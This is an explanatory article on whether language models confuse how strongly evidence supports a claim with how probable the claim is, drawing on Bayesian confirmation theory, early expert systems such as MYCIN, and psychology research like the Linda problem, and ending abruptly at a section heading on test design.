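# Do language models confuse how much evidence supports a claim with how probable it is?

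## What is the difference between supporting a claim and making it probable?

Evidential support is how much a piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of a claim, while posterior probability is how probable the claim is given that evidence. Evidence can make a claim much more probable and still leave it improbable, and a claim can be very probable even when the latest evidence for it is weak or counts against it. Philosophers of science have argued about how the two relate since the 1940s in confirmation theory, where they call evidential support "incremental confirmation". Psychologists and builders of medical software encountered the same problem in their own work.

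People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, both how likely something is and how much a study or test result should matter. A model that answers both questions with the same number will often be wrong about one of them.

### Bayes' rule

Take a claim H and a piece of evidence E. The prior probability, P(H), is how probable the claim is before one takes E into account. "Prior" here means prior to E and nothing more; it already includes everything else one knows. The posterior probability is P(H | E), the probability of H given E. Bayes' rule connects them:

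P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The same rule holds for the negation, not-H. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E), which is often the hardest term to estimate, and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and is irrelevant if the ratio is exactly 1.

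Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Writing log-odds for log(p/(1−p)),

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of evidence

where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence*, trace this quantity to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who proposed it in 1878 and chose the name because the contributions of separate findings add up like weights on a scale. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good came upon it again in the twentieth century. One can add up the weights of single findings in this simple way only if the findings are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Two newspaper stories that draw on one press release fail that condition.

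Some papers use "weight" for a separate quantity, the amount of evidence behind a probability, measured by the number of observations. For example, one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, and another coin is bent and has never been tossed. It may be reasonable to give both a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but five heads in a row should change the estimate for the bent coin much more.

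### A rare disease and a small trial

Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of the people who have it and 5% of the people who don't. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.90/0.05, or 18. For someone with no symptoms or other reason for suspicion, the prior probability is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. A positive result raises the odds to 18 to 999, a posterior probability of about 1.8%. In base-10 logarithms of the odds, the same calculation is −3.00 + 1.26 = −1.74.

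Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100,000 people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 99,900 without it, 4,995 also test positive. So 90 of the 5,085 people who test positive have the disease, or about 1.8%.

The positive result is strong evidence by most standards, since it multiplied the odds of disease by 18, but the patient is still almost certainly healthy. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, give the example of a positive AIDS test, which is evidence of the disease in the sense of adding to the case, even though a false alarm may still be the more likely explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) points out that the claim "the patient is healthy" remains highly probable even though the result counts against it. With the numbers above, its probability falls from 99.9% to 98.2%. A second positive result would raise the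 probability of disease to about 24%, and a third to about 85%, provided that the errors are independent. They may well not be if the same feature of a patient's blood misleads the test each time.

Suppose several earlier trials have made it 95% probable that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a small new trial finds no significant effect. Trials of that size find a significant effect 24% of the time if a drug like this works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. A null result therefore has a probability of 0.76 if the drug works and 0.95 if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The odds that the drug works fall from 19 to 1 to about 15 to 1, and the probability falls from 95% to about 94%. It would be a mistake to call the new trial evidence for the drug because the drug still probably works, and a worse mistake to conclude from the trial that the drug probably doesn't work.

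### Carnap, Popper and the word "confirms"

Some careful people still mixed the two quantities up in the middle of the twentieth century, even though none of this arithmetic was in dispute. Rudolf Carnap, who with Carl Hempel founded the modern study of confirmation, used "degree of confirmation" in his *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) both for the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence and for the change that evidence makes to that probability.

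In 1954, Karl Popper argued against equating a claim's degree of confirmation with its probability. In his example, a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and someone reports that it is not yellow. The probability that it is blue rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and the probability that it is not red falls from 3/4 to 2/3. The report supports "blue" and undermines "not red", but "not red" is still twice as probable as "blue". Equating confirmation with probability would therefore mean that the report confirmed the claim it undermined more than the claim it supported, which Popper called absurd.

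Carnap's defenders replied that the criticism was purely verbal, and in a way it was, since nobody had made an error in the calculus. But when one word is used for two quantities, people are easily led to infer one from the other, and the example with the counter shows that this inference can be wrong even about whether the evidence supports a claim or counts against it. Popper went on to argue that science should not aim at high probability at all, because bold and informative theories are improbable. That thesis is much more contentious, and the example does not depend on it.

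Carnap distinguished firmness from increase in firmness in the 1962 preface to the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Firmness is how probable the hypothesis is on the evidence, and increase in firmness is how much new evidence raises that probability. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon later discussed how unclear the first edition had been about this distinction. The terms still vary. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle, 2023) distinguishes overall support, meaning the probability of a hypothesis in light of the total evidence, from incremental support.

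The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case, discussed by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which a father is suspected of abusing his child. If the child reports abuse, a forensic psychiatrist says this confirms the father's guilt. If the child reports none, the psychiatrist says this confirms it too, since violence may have frightened the child into denial. Both verdicts can be correct as statements about firmness, because guilt may be more probable than not whatever the child says. But they cannot both be correct about increase in firmness. The prior probability of guilt is an average of the posterior probabilities given each possible answer, so if one answer raises the probability, the other must lower it. An expert who switches between the two senses can present any testimony as further evidence of guilt.

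Hempel's own theory confused the same two senses of confirmation. Maher (2005) shows this in *Confirmation Theory* by identifying which sense each of Hempel's principles fits. One principle was that observing an F that is also G confirms "All F are G". This is plausible only for increase in firmness (raising a claim's probability), because a single black raven cannot make it probable that all ravens are black. Another was that the hypotheses confirmed by a piece of evidence must be consistent with one another. This holds for firmness (making a claim probable), since two incompatible hypotheses cannot both have a probability above one half, but it fails for increase in firmness. For example, if a fair coin is tossed twice, "heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each start at 1/4, and a first toss of heads raises both to 1/2, although they exclude each other. Carnap had already criticized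 Hempel for this confusion in 1962.

Maher argues that "confirms" in ordinary speech means neither supporting a claim nor making it probable. The hypothesis that a fair coin will land heads on all of its next 1,000 tosses doubles in probability when the first toss lands heads, but nobody would say that the toss had confirmed it. Nor would anyone say that rain outside confirms that triangles have three sides, although that claim is certain given the rain. Hájek and Joyce think that the ordinary notion has elements of both concepts. On either view, a question such as "How well does this study confirm the claim?" doesn't specify which quantity the person wants, so an answer that looks confused may reflect a reasonable reading of a loose question.

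### Four ways to measure support

Posterior probability is one number and its definition is settled. Support has several rival measures. These four have had the most attention:

- The difference measure is the posterior minus the prior.
- The ratio measure is the posterior divided by the prior.
- The log likelihood ratio is the weight of evidence already defined.
- The relative distance measure, Z, is the share of the available distance that the evidence covers. If the evidence raises the probability, Z is (posterior − prior)/(1 − prior). If the evidence lowers it, Z is (posterior − prior)/prior.

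For a likelihood ratio of 10 they come out as follows.

| Prior | Posterior | Difference | Posterior ÷ prior | Likelihood ratio (base-10 log) | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 0.08 | 9.2 | 10 (1) | 0.08 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 0.41 | 1.8 | 10 (1) | 0.82 |
| 90% | 98.9% | 0.09 | 1.1 | 10 (1) | 0.89 |

When the prior falls from 50% to 1%, the difference between posterior and prior drops from 0.41 to 0.08, while the ratio of posterior to prior rises from 1.8 to 9.2. Only the likelihood ratio stays the same. With prior p and likelihood ratio L, the posterior is Lp/(1 + p(L−1)). Dividing by p gives the ratio measure, L/(1 + p(L−1)), which shrinks as the prior grows. For supporting evidence, Z is p(L−1)/(1 + p(L−1)), which grows with the prior. The difference is Z times (1 − p), so it is small when the prior is near 0 or 1 and largest somewhere in between.

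These disagreements are large. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, collected eight measures from the literature and constructed four pairs of evidence and hypothesis that each measure ranks in a different order. In one pair, the evidence raises the hypothesis's probability from 2% to 32%; in another, from 70% to 98%. The differences are close (0.30 and 0.28), and so are the likelihood ratios (about 23 and 21). But the ratio of posterior to prior is much higher in the first pair (16 against 1.4), while Z is much higher in the second (0.93 against 0.31).

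The case for each measure rests mostly on a principle that it satisfies and the others violate. The likelihood ratio satisfies modularity, the principle that if two findings are independent given the claim and given its negation, the support from one should not depend on whether the other is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof that, under two basic assumptions about what a measure of support must be like, only the likelihood ratio and its rescalings have this property. The property is attractive in a laboratory, where people want to state how strongly a test result supports a diagnosis without first knowing anything else about the patient.

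The argument for Z starts from a logical requirement, set by Crupi and colleagues, that conclusive evidence always count for more than inconclusive evidence. The difference measure violates it. If a card drawn from an ordinary deck is a jack, that proves it is not the ace of spades, but the probability of that claim was already 51/52, so the measure gives the proof a value of only 0.02. Learning that a card is red raises the probability that it is a heart from 1/4 to 1/2, and the measure gives that evidence 0.25, although the card may still be a diamond. Crupi and colleagues found that only one of the eight measures, which ranks evidence exactly as the likelihood ratio does, met their requirement. They then divided each of the other seven by the largest value it could reach for the hypothesis and evidence in question, and all seven became the same formula, Z.

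Few people still defend the ratio of posterior to prior as a measure of support. There is no agreement on which of the other three is best, and Hájek and Joyce doubt that there needs to be, because different measures may answer different questions. They imagine Ellen, a randomly chosen citizen of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, and the claim that Ellen is not a Buddhist. Learning that Ellen is a Baptist or learning that Ellen is a Catholic would make the claim certain, so the two facts give equal support if support is measured by the change from prior to posterior. But the probability of the claim would fall to 20% if Ellen were not a Baptist, and would stay above 99% if Ellen were not a Catholic. The case for the claim therefore depends much more on the possibility that Ellen is a Baptist, and a measure that compares the posterior given E with the posterior given not-E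 reflects this difference.

The four measures in the list agree on whether a finding supports a claim or counts against it. They also agree on which of two findings supports a given claim more, as long as the prior is the same for both. They disagree about how support compares across claims with different priors. A rating of support that changes with the prior is therefore an error under the likelihood ratio but acceptable under the difference or Z, which complicates testing a model's ratings. Support is different from the posterior under all four measures.

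### An early case in artificial intelligence

This confusion appeared in computer programs long before it appeared in language models. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, used rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis". Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1. The designers meant this factor to represent a change in belief, and their formula for it is identical to Z.

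Certainty factors were treated as modular, with one number per rule whatever the doctor already knew, but a finding's certainty factor depends on how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. In the 1980s, Horvitz and Heckerman gave the example of a hypothesis with a prior of 1% and a finding with a likelihood ratio of 99. The finding raises the hypothesis to 50%, which gives a certainty factor of about 0.5. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it from 50% to 99%, and that finding's certainty factor would be 0.98.

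The designers had also remarked, correctly, that the certainty factor nearly equals the posterior probability when the prior is close to zero. Horvitz and Heckerman report that this led people to collect posterior probabilities from the medical experts and enter them where changes in belief belonged. Taken literally, this is absurd. If a number depends only on the finding and the disease, and is also the posterior, then earlier evidence has no effect on the posterior.

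INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, had a similar flaw. Its builders asked experts how strongly to consider a diagnosis given a single finding, which is close to asking for a posterior probability. The program then added the answers as though they were weights of evidence. Each answer already reflected how common the disease was, so adding five of them in effect counted the disease's prevalence five times. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), a paper from the same period, proposed redefining MYCIN's certainty factors strictly as changes in belief and wording the question to experts so that it could only refer to a change. Asking a language model for "a confidence score from 0 to 100" raises the same problem, because the wording doesn't specify whether the score should measure a change in belief or the resulting belief.

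### Two directions of confusion

People can let the prior affect how strong they think the evidence is, or judge the posterior by the strength of the evidence alone. The first mistake, in which evidence seems stronger because the claim was already believable, is the plausibility effect. Suppose two trials have the same design, size and statistical result, but one finds that regular exercise improves sleep and the other finds that a magnetic bracelet does. A reader who calls the exercise trial better evidence, but can't point to any difference in the trials themselves, is probably judging the evidence by its conclusion. In an extreme form, the effect can lead someone to count evidence against a claim as evidence for it, as when they cite the null result on the blood-pressure drug in its favour because the drug still probably works.

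Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a claim probable because the evidence for it is strong, while giving too little weight to its prior probability. A doctor who learns that the test for the rare disease has a likelihood ratio of 18 and tells the patient that the disease is 95% certain ignores the prior entirely. That figure would be correct if the patient's odds had been even before the test, but for the patient in the example it is more than fifty times too high.

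The two errors are easy to tell apart on the log-odds scale, where the prior plus the weight of evidence should equal the posterior. In the plausibility effect, some of the prior is wrongly counted as part of the weight. In base-rate neglect, the prior is partly or wholly left out of the sum. One person can make both errors on different occasions, and psychologists have looked for each of them in human judgment. Finding that a model avoids one error is no evidence that it avoids the other.

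Whether a language model makes either error depends partly on how researchers get a number from it. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can ask the model to state a probability in words or digits, or they can read the probability it assigns to the tokens of an answer. This choice and the wording around it are together called the elicitation, which can greatly change the number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text that came before each answer. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

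The number a model gives when asked for its confidence has a different origin. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) intervened on the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found that a confidence signal forms immediately after the answer, before any request for a rating, and that the model later uses this stored signal to produce its rating. The signal also contains information that the token probabilities lack. Both studies dealt mostly with a model's confidence in its own answers to factual questions, which is simpler than judging how probable a disputed claim is in light of a new finding.

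Researchers usually evaluate a model's stated probabilities by calibration, which is how closely they match how often the claims turn out true. Because calibration checks posteriors, a model could be well calibrated and still misjudge how strongly a single piece of evidence supports a claim. For example, a posterior of 9% can come from a prior of 1% and strong evidence, or from a prior of 9% and no evidence.

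## Do people confuse the two?

Psychologists have studied both errors in people for decades, and their experiments are useful for studying language models. The best designs use cases where the better-supported claim is the less probable one, so a wrong answer shows which quantity the person judged. Models also learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's habits of judgment.

Relations of support also appear in the statistics of ordinary text. Pointwise mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two words are associated, compares the probability that both appear in a passage with what that probability would be if the words were unrelated. It is the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior, one of the measures of support in the previous section. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* (Tentori, 2020) cites work in which word associations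 computed from large collections of text predicted people's errors about how often words occur together.

### The Linda problem

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and she majored in philosophy. As a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

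Between 80% and 90% of them ranked the second statement above the first. That ranking can't be right, since every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is a bank teller. Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Many critics suspected that participants had read the question differently. People might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, so researchers added that combination as a separate option. They might take "probable" to mean plausible or easy to imagine, so other researchers had them bet real money on future events. "And" is also ambiguous, since "she invited friends and colleagues" does not mean that she invited only colleagues who were also friends. One team therefore reminded its bettors that both events had to happen for them to win. Fewer people made the mistake under these controls, but Tentori's review concludes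 that a suitable scenario still produces it in more than half of judgments, even with careful wording.

### How the less probable claim can have more support

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge by representativeness, meaning how well Linda's description fits a typical member of each group. Critics found this too vague to predict when the fallacy would occur. In 2001 Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths made it precise by defining representativeness as the weight of evidence. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008) developed a similar idea into a general account in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*. They argued that people who commit the fallacy have usually judged correctly how strongly the evidence supports each claim, but then report that as its probability.

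To see how this could work, write L for Linda's description, B for "bank teller" and F for "feminist". Bank tellers are either feminists or not, so

P(B) = P(B and F) + P(B and not-F)

The same equation holds after one has read the description, with every probability conditional on L. Since no term can be negative, "B and F" can never be more probable than B. But suppose the description makes Linda no more likely to be a bank teller, yet more likely to be a feminist if she is a bank teller. The probability of "B and not-F" must then fall. Since the change in P(B) is the sum of the changes in the two terms on the right, the probability of "B and F" must rise more than P(B) does, or fall less.

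Invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 women fit Linda's description.

| | Bank teller | Bank teller and feminist |
|---|---|---|
| Among all 100,000 women | 1,000 | 100 |
| Among the 1,000 who fit the description | 5 | 3 |
| Prior probability | 1% | 0.1% |
| Posterior probability | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.5 | 3 |

The description halves the probability that Linda is a bank teller and triples the probability that she is a feminist bank teller. The first claim is still more probable, but the description is evidence against it and for the second. This holds on all four measures of support, and Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori proved that their general result doesn't depend on the choice of measure either.

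On this account, the conjunction fallacy is related to base-rate neglect. People who rank claims by how much the evidence supports them ignore how rare feminist bank tellers are to begin with.

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach tested the account in three experiments. In the first, people tended to commit the fallacy in cases that did not meet the conditions Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori had set. In the other two, the cases met all the conditions and people tended not to commit it. Schupbach concluded that support was at best a weak cause of the fallacy. Tentori and Crupi replied that the results did not undermine the proposal as they had intended it, and they added new data. The results show that support does not determine exactly when the fallacy occurs. They do not show whether support matters more than its main rival, the probability of the added part. Testing that requires cases in which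 the two predict opposite results.

### Music lessons and umbrellas

In the Linda problem, the description strongly supports "Linda is a feminist", which is also probable. "Linda owns black shoes" is even more probable, because nearly every woman owns a pair, but nothing in the description supports it. If adding a probable claim were enough to cause the conjunction fallacy, people should be especially prone to rank "bank teller and owns black shoes" above "bank teller". *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) opens with this thought experiment and then reports four experiments with the same design.

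One of them concerned O., who has a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three hypotheses:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants judged that the degree supported "gives music lessons" more than "owns an umbrella". They also judged owning an umbrella more probable, since almost everyone owns one. Of the fallacious answers, 83% picked the music lessons and 17% the umbrella.

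Another experiment described a Russian woman who lives in New York and compared "interpreter", which her background supports, with "not an interpreter", which is more probable. The remaining two experiments gave no description and relied on a link between the two parts of the claim. For example, being Swiss supports being able to ski more than it supports having a driving license, although having a license is more probable. Here, 79% of the fallacious answers picked skiing and 21% picked the license.

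These results are hard to reconcile with several older explanations. According to one family of theories, people average the probabilities of the two parts. If so, the umbrella should have raised the average more than the music lessons did. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people reason by the probability calculus but with random noise. Noise reverses the order of two probabilities most often when they are close. If 95% of expert mountaineers own an umbrella, "mountaineer and owns an umbrella" is almost as probable as "mountaineer", so people should rank those two in the wrong order most often. In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality* (2016), Crupi and Tentori based their reply to Costello and Watts on the recent experimental findings.

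Some of the gap between 83% and 17% may, however, be due to relevance. Chung, Dorst, Mandelkern and colleagues (2025), in *The conjunction fallacy*, pointed out that music lessons are relevant to a conversation about a violinist and umbrellas are not. A listener may pass over the umbrella option just because it seems odd to mention it. In two experiments, they made the added part relevant without changing its probability or its support, and the fallacy became more common. These results don't show how much of the gap is due to relevance, and they don't rule out an effect of support.

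Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) posed a more direct challenge in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*. They asked 80 students and university staff for probabilities in five scenarios, including Linda and the violinist, and then for ratings of support. Between 33% and 44% committed the fallacy, depending on the scenario. In the three scenarios with a description, people who thought the description gave more support to the added part were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. People who thought the description counted against the other part, such as "bank teller", were more likely to commit it. That finding does fit the account. In the two scenarios without a description, more perceived support did go with more fallacies once the analysis allowed for individual differences.

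Fisk and colleagues did not find the main predicted effect, but they tested something narrower than Tentori, Crupi and Russo did. They chose five added parts that were all well supported, so they could compare people who saw strong support with people who saw somewhat less. None of their scenarios included a probable but unsupported alternative like the umbrella.

### The quantum reply and the anemic patient

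Tentori, Crupi and Russo had also argued that their results refuted a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues (2015) defended the model in *The conjunction fallacy, confirmation, and quantum theory*. The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow of length one in a space of possible answers. The probability of a "yes" is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the part of the space that stands for "yes". In this model, people can consider some pairs of questions together but have to take others one at a time, in which case answering the first question moves the arrow before they reach the second.

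With the numbers that Busemeyer and colleagues chose for Linda, "bank teller" alone gets a probability of 0.07. Someone judging "feminist and bank teller" starts with the likelier part, "feminist", which gets 0.84. After picturing Linda as a feminist, they give "bank teller" about 0.35, so the conjunction gets 0.29, which is higher than "bank teller" alone. Shoes and jobs are easy to consider together, so "bank teller and owns black shoes" gets only 0.06, which is below 0.07, and no fallacy occurs.

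Similar calculations reproduced the pattern in all four experiments, so the results are consistent with the model. This fit is weak evidence for the model, however, because Busemeyer and colleagues picked the numbers afterwards and themselves call them somewhat arbitrary. The effect of question order is better evidence. The model predicts more fallacies when people judge the conjunction before they judge "bank teller" alone, and a 2003 experiment found the fallacy only in that order. Experimenters have also nearly eliminated the fallacy by helping people see all the combinations at once, for example in a two-way table. The support account predicts neither effect.

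The quantum model also has a serious difficulty. As Busemeyer and colleagues acknowledge, it implies that people never judge a conjunction more probable than both of its parts, but experienced doctors have done so. Tentori's review describes a 2018 study in which 82 internists considered a 50-year-old man with chronic anemia and normal-sized red blood cells. Thalassemia trait, an inherited blood condition, typically makes the cells small, and alcoholism typically makes them large. Normal-sized cells are therefore evidence against either diagnosis alone, but a patient with both conditions could well have them. When the internists ranked the possibilities by probability, 49% put "thalassemia trait and alcoholism" above both "thalassemia trait" and "alcoholism". The list included "thalassemia trait and no alcoholism" as a separate option, so the internists had little reason to read "thalassemia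 trait" as excluding alcoholism.

The support account fits these answers well, since the blood test supports only the combination. A third idea, from the philosopher Stephan Hartmann, might also fit them. He suggests that people who commit the fallacy are judging how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence. In May 2026, *The conjunction fallacy in perception* (Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger) still called the fallacy's cognitive roots unclear. We can't conclude that confusing support with probability is the whole cause, but the umbrella and anemia results are difficult to explain if people are only making a noisy or careless estimate of probability.

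### Judging support more accurately than probability

If people mistake support for probability, they should at least be good at judging support. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016), in *Judging the Probability of Hypotheses Versus the Impact of Evidence*, tested this by asking people to judge both support (which they call "impact") and probability for the same material. They first asked 200 undergraduates at University College London dozens of personal questions, such as whether they had a driving license, liked cigars or could ski. From the answers, they calculated the true probability of each trait among male and among female students, and how strongly a student's sex supported their having the trait.

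The researchers then picked 28 traits and paired each with "X is a male student" and "X is a female student", which made 56 arguments. Half of the arguments had a probable conclusion and half an improbable one. Within each half, the evidence supported the conclusion, counted against it or made no difference equally often. New participants from the same university judged how probable each conclusion was and how much the evidence supported it, then judged all 56 arguments again seven to ten days later.

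The judgments of support were more accurate than the judgments of probability and changed less between the two sessions. The support judgments also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments, as one would expect if people partly infer probability from their sense of support. Inferring probability this way usually causes little error, because well-supported claims tend to be probable. It fails mainly when the prior is very low, as with the rare disease in the previous section.

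Tentori, Chater and Crupi suggest that people are more sensitive to support than to probability because support changes less when background conditions change. For example, a test's likelihood ratio may stay the same when a disease becomes ten times as common.

The only evidence in that study was a person's sex, about which everyone has a lifetime of impressions. In *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*, Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2020) removed background knowledge and most of the wording problems. They showed 104 students sets of simple figures for three or four seconds. The computer then picked one figure and revealed one feature, such as "circle", and the students predicted another, such as whether it was black or white. Each correct prediction earned €0.15.

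Suppose a figure is drawn at random from a set of 12 black circles, 12 white circles, 4 black triangles and 20 white triangles. A third of the figures are black, so learning that the figure is a circle raises the probability that it is black from 33% to 50% and lowers the probability that it is white from 67% to 50%. Someone who judges by probability should then have no preference between the two colors, while someone who judges by support should say black.

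Mangiarulo and colleagues built their sets in pairs with the same posterior probability and opposite support. Across the three experiments, participants chose the supported answer 57%, 59% and 63% of the time, although it was no more probable on average than the other one. When one answer was more probable, they made more mistakes if the evidence counted against it:

| Experiment | Errors when the evidence supported the more probable answer | Errors when the evidence counted against it |
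|---|---|---|
| 1: color and shape | 33% | 48% |
| 2: pattern and shape | 30% | 49% |
| 3: curvature and orientation of lines | 27% | 53% |

Participants in the last column did about as well as chance. The probabilities in these sets were never more uneven than 60% to 40%, so the experiments cannot show whether support would also mislead people when one answer is far more probable. The effect was also missing in some conditions. In the first experiment, people who learned the color of a figure picked the supported shape 70% of the time, but those who learned the shape picked the supported color only 45% of the time. Mangiarulo and colleagues suspect that shape was not noticeable enough for people to use as evidence, so they guessed based on how common each color was.

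### Judging evidence by its conclusion

The plausibility effect works in the other direction, with people's existing beliefs affecting how good they think the evidence is. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same research, and each side found the evidence for its own view more convincing. The psychologists who ran the experiment suggested that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and look for flaws in the rest.

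Scientific training doesn't remove the effect. Jonathan Koehler reported in 1993 that graduate students in the sciences rated research reports as higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs, especially when those beliefs were strong. He found the same tendency among working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. The tendency was stronger in general judgments, such as the quality of the methods, than in specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 people predicted a study's outcome before reading the report. Those whose predictions matched the result rated the study's methods more highly and its findings as more important and interesting.

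Some of this may be reasonable, as Koehler also argued, because a report that contradicts something well established is more likely than other reports to come from a bad study. Suppose half of all studies are sound and reach the right conclusion 90% of the time, while the other half are worthless and reach it 50% of the time. A reader who is 95% sure of a claim should expect a sound study to contradict it 14% of the time (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) and a worthless one to contradict it 50% of the time. After seeing a report against the claim, the reader should therefore lower the probability that the study is sound from 50% to about 22%. A report in favor of the claim should raise it to about 63%.

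When readers can't check a study's quality directly, their prior can properly affect how good the study seems, but it should not then affect how much weight they give it. Before its conclusion is known, the study has an even chance of being sound, and a report against the claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. This lowers a reader's confidence in the claim from 95% to 89%. If the reader first lowers the study's chance of being sound to 22% because of its conclusion, and then calculates the likelihood ratio from that figure, the ratio is 0.70 and confidence falls only to 93%. This uses the prior twice, once to discount the study and again to update on it. Both the reasonable response and the mistaken one begin with a lower rating for the unwelcome study, so a quality rating alone can't distinguish them.

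### Strong impressions from little evidence

People also make mistakes about the amount of evidence. In *Decision Under Conflict*, Tversky (1990) described work with Dale Griffin, which they published in 1992. They argued that people focus on how extreme the evidence is and pay too little attention to how much of it there is or how reliable it is. Griffin and Tversky called extremeness "strength" and called amount and reliability "weight". A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength but low weight. Their "weight" is different from the weight of evidence.

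Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and the favored side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favors heads by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the probability depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. Five heads in five tosses and 19 heads in 33 tosses both give a difference of five, so both make it 88% probable that the coin favors heads, though the first result looks far more impressive. In experiments with samples of this kind, Griffin and Tversky found that people gave too high a probability after a small sample with an extreme proportion and too low a probability after a large sample with a moderate one.

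The finding resolved an old disagreement. Ward Edwards concluded in the 1960s that people revise their beliefs too little, while Tversky and Kahneman found in 1971 that researchers were much too confident that results from small samples would replicate. Edwards had mostly shown people large samples with moderate proportions, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had asked about fairly large effects in small samples.

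Griffin and Tversky extended the idea to forecasts, where nobody can count the observations and the explanation is more speculative. They asked 111 undergraduates about 12 events in the coming two weeks, such as football results and television ratings. The students were 77% confident on average and right 62% of the time. Another 60 students predicted which side they would take on social and political questions, then answered the questions some months later. They were 81% confident on average and right 87% of the time. Griffin and Tversky suggest that people know a great deal about themselves but form only moderate impressions from that knowledge, whereas they readily form strong impressions about events they know little about.

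## How can one test whether a model confuses the two?

The design of the umbrella experiments, which set support against probability, also works for language models. Researchers have more control over models than over people. They can choose both the prior and the strength of the evidence, and they can ask the same question hundreds of times in new conversations so that no answer influences the next.

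### Crossing the prior with the evidence

One way is to ask the model about an invented infection that has two blood tests. At one clinic 5% of patients have the infection, and at another 60% do. The more accurate test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 4% of uninfected ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. The less accurate test is positive for 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, a ratio of 2. Pairing each clinic with each test gives four patients, each of whom has just tested positive.

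| Prior | Likelihood ratio | Posterior | Difference | Posterior ÷ prior | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 9.5% | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 20 | 51% | 0.46 | 10.3 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 2 | 75% | 0.15 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| 60% | 20 | 97% | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.92 |

Both tests catch 80% of infections, so a model can't tell them apart by looking only at how often infected people test positive.

For each patient, the researcher asks the model three questions, each in a separate conversation: how probable the infection was before the test, how probable it is now, and how strongly the positive result supports it.

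Comparing a positive result on the accurate test at the 5% clinic with one on the cheap test at the 60% clinic can reveal whether a model confuses evidence with probability. Among 1,000 patients at the 5% clinic, the accurate test is positive for 40 of the 50 who are infected and 38 of the 950 who aren't, so a patient who tests positive has a 51% chance of being infected. Among 1,000 patients at the 60% clinic, the cheap test is positive for 480 of the 600 who are infected and 160 of the 400 who aren't, so the chance is 75%. The accurate test provides much stronger evidence, but the patient who took the cheap test is more likely to be infected, so a model that ranks the same patient first for both evidence and probability has got at least one of them wrong.

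Most pairs of examples would not reveal whether a model confuses support with probability. For example, support and probability rank the accurate test at the 60% clinic and the cheap test at the 5% clinic in the same order, so a model could answer both questions correctly while tracking only one quantity. Examples from ordinary life have the same weakness, because well-supported claims tend to be probable.

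### The slopes to expect

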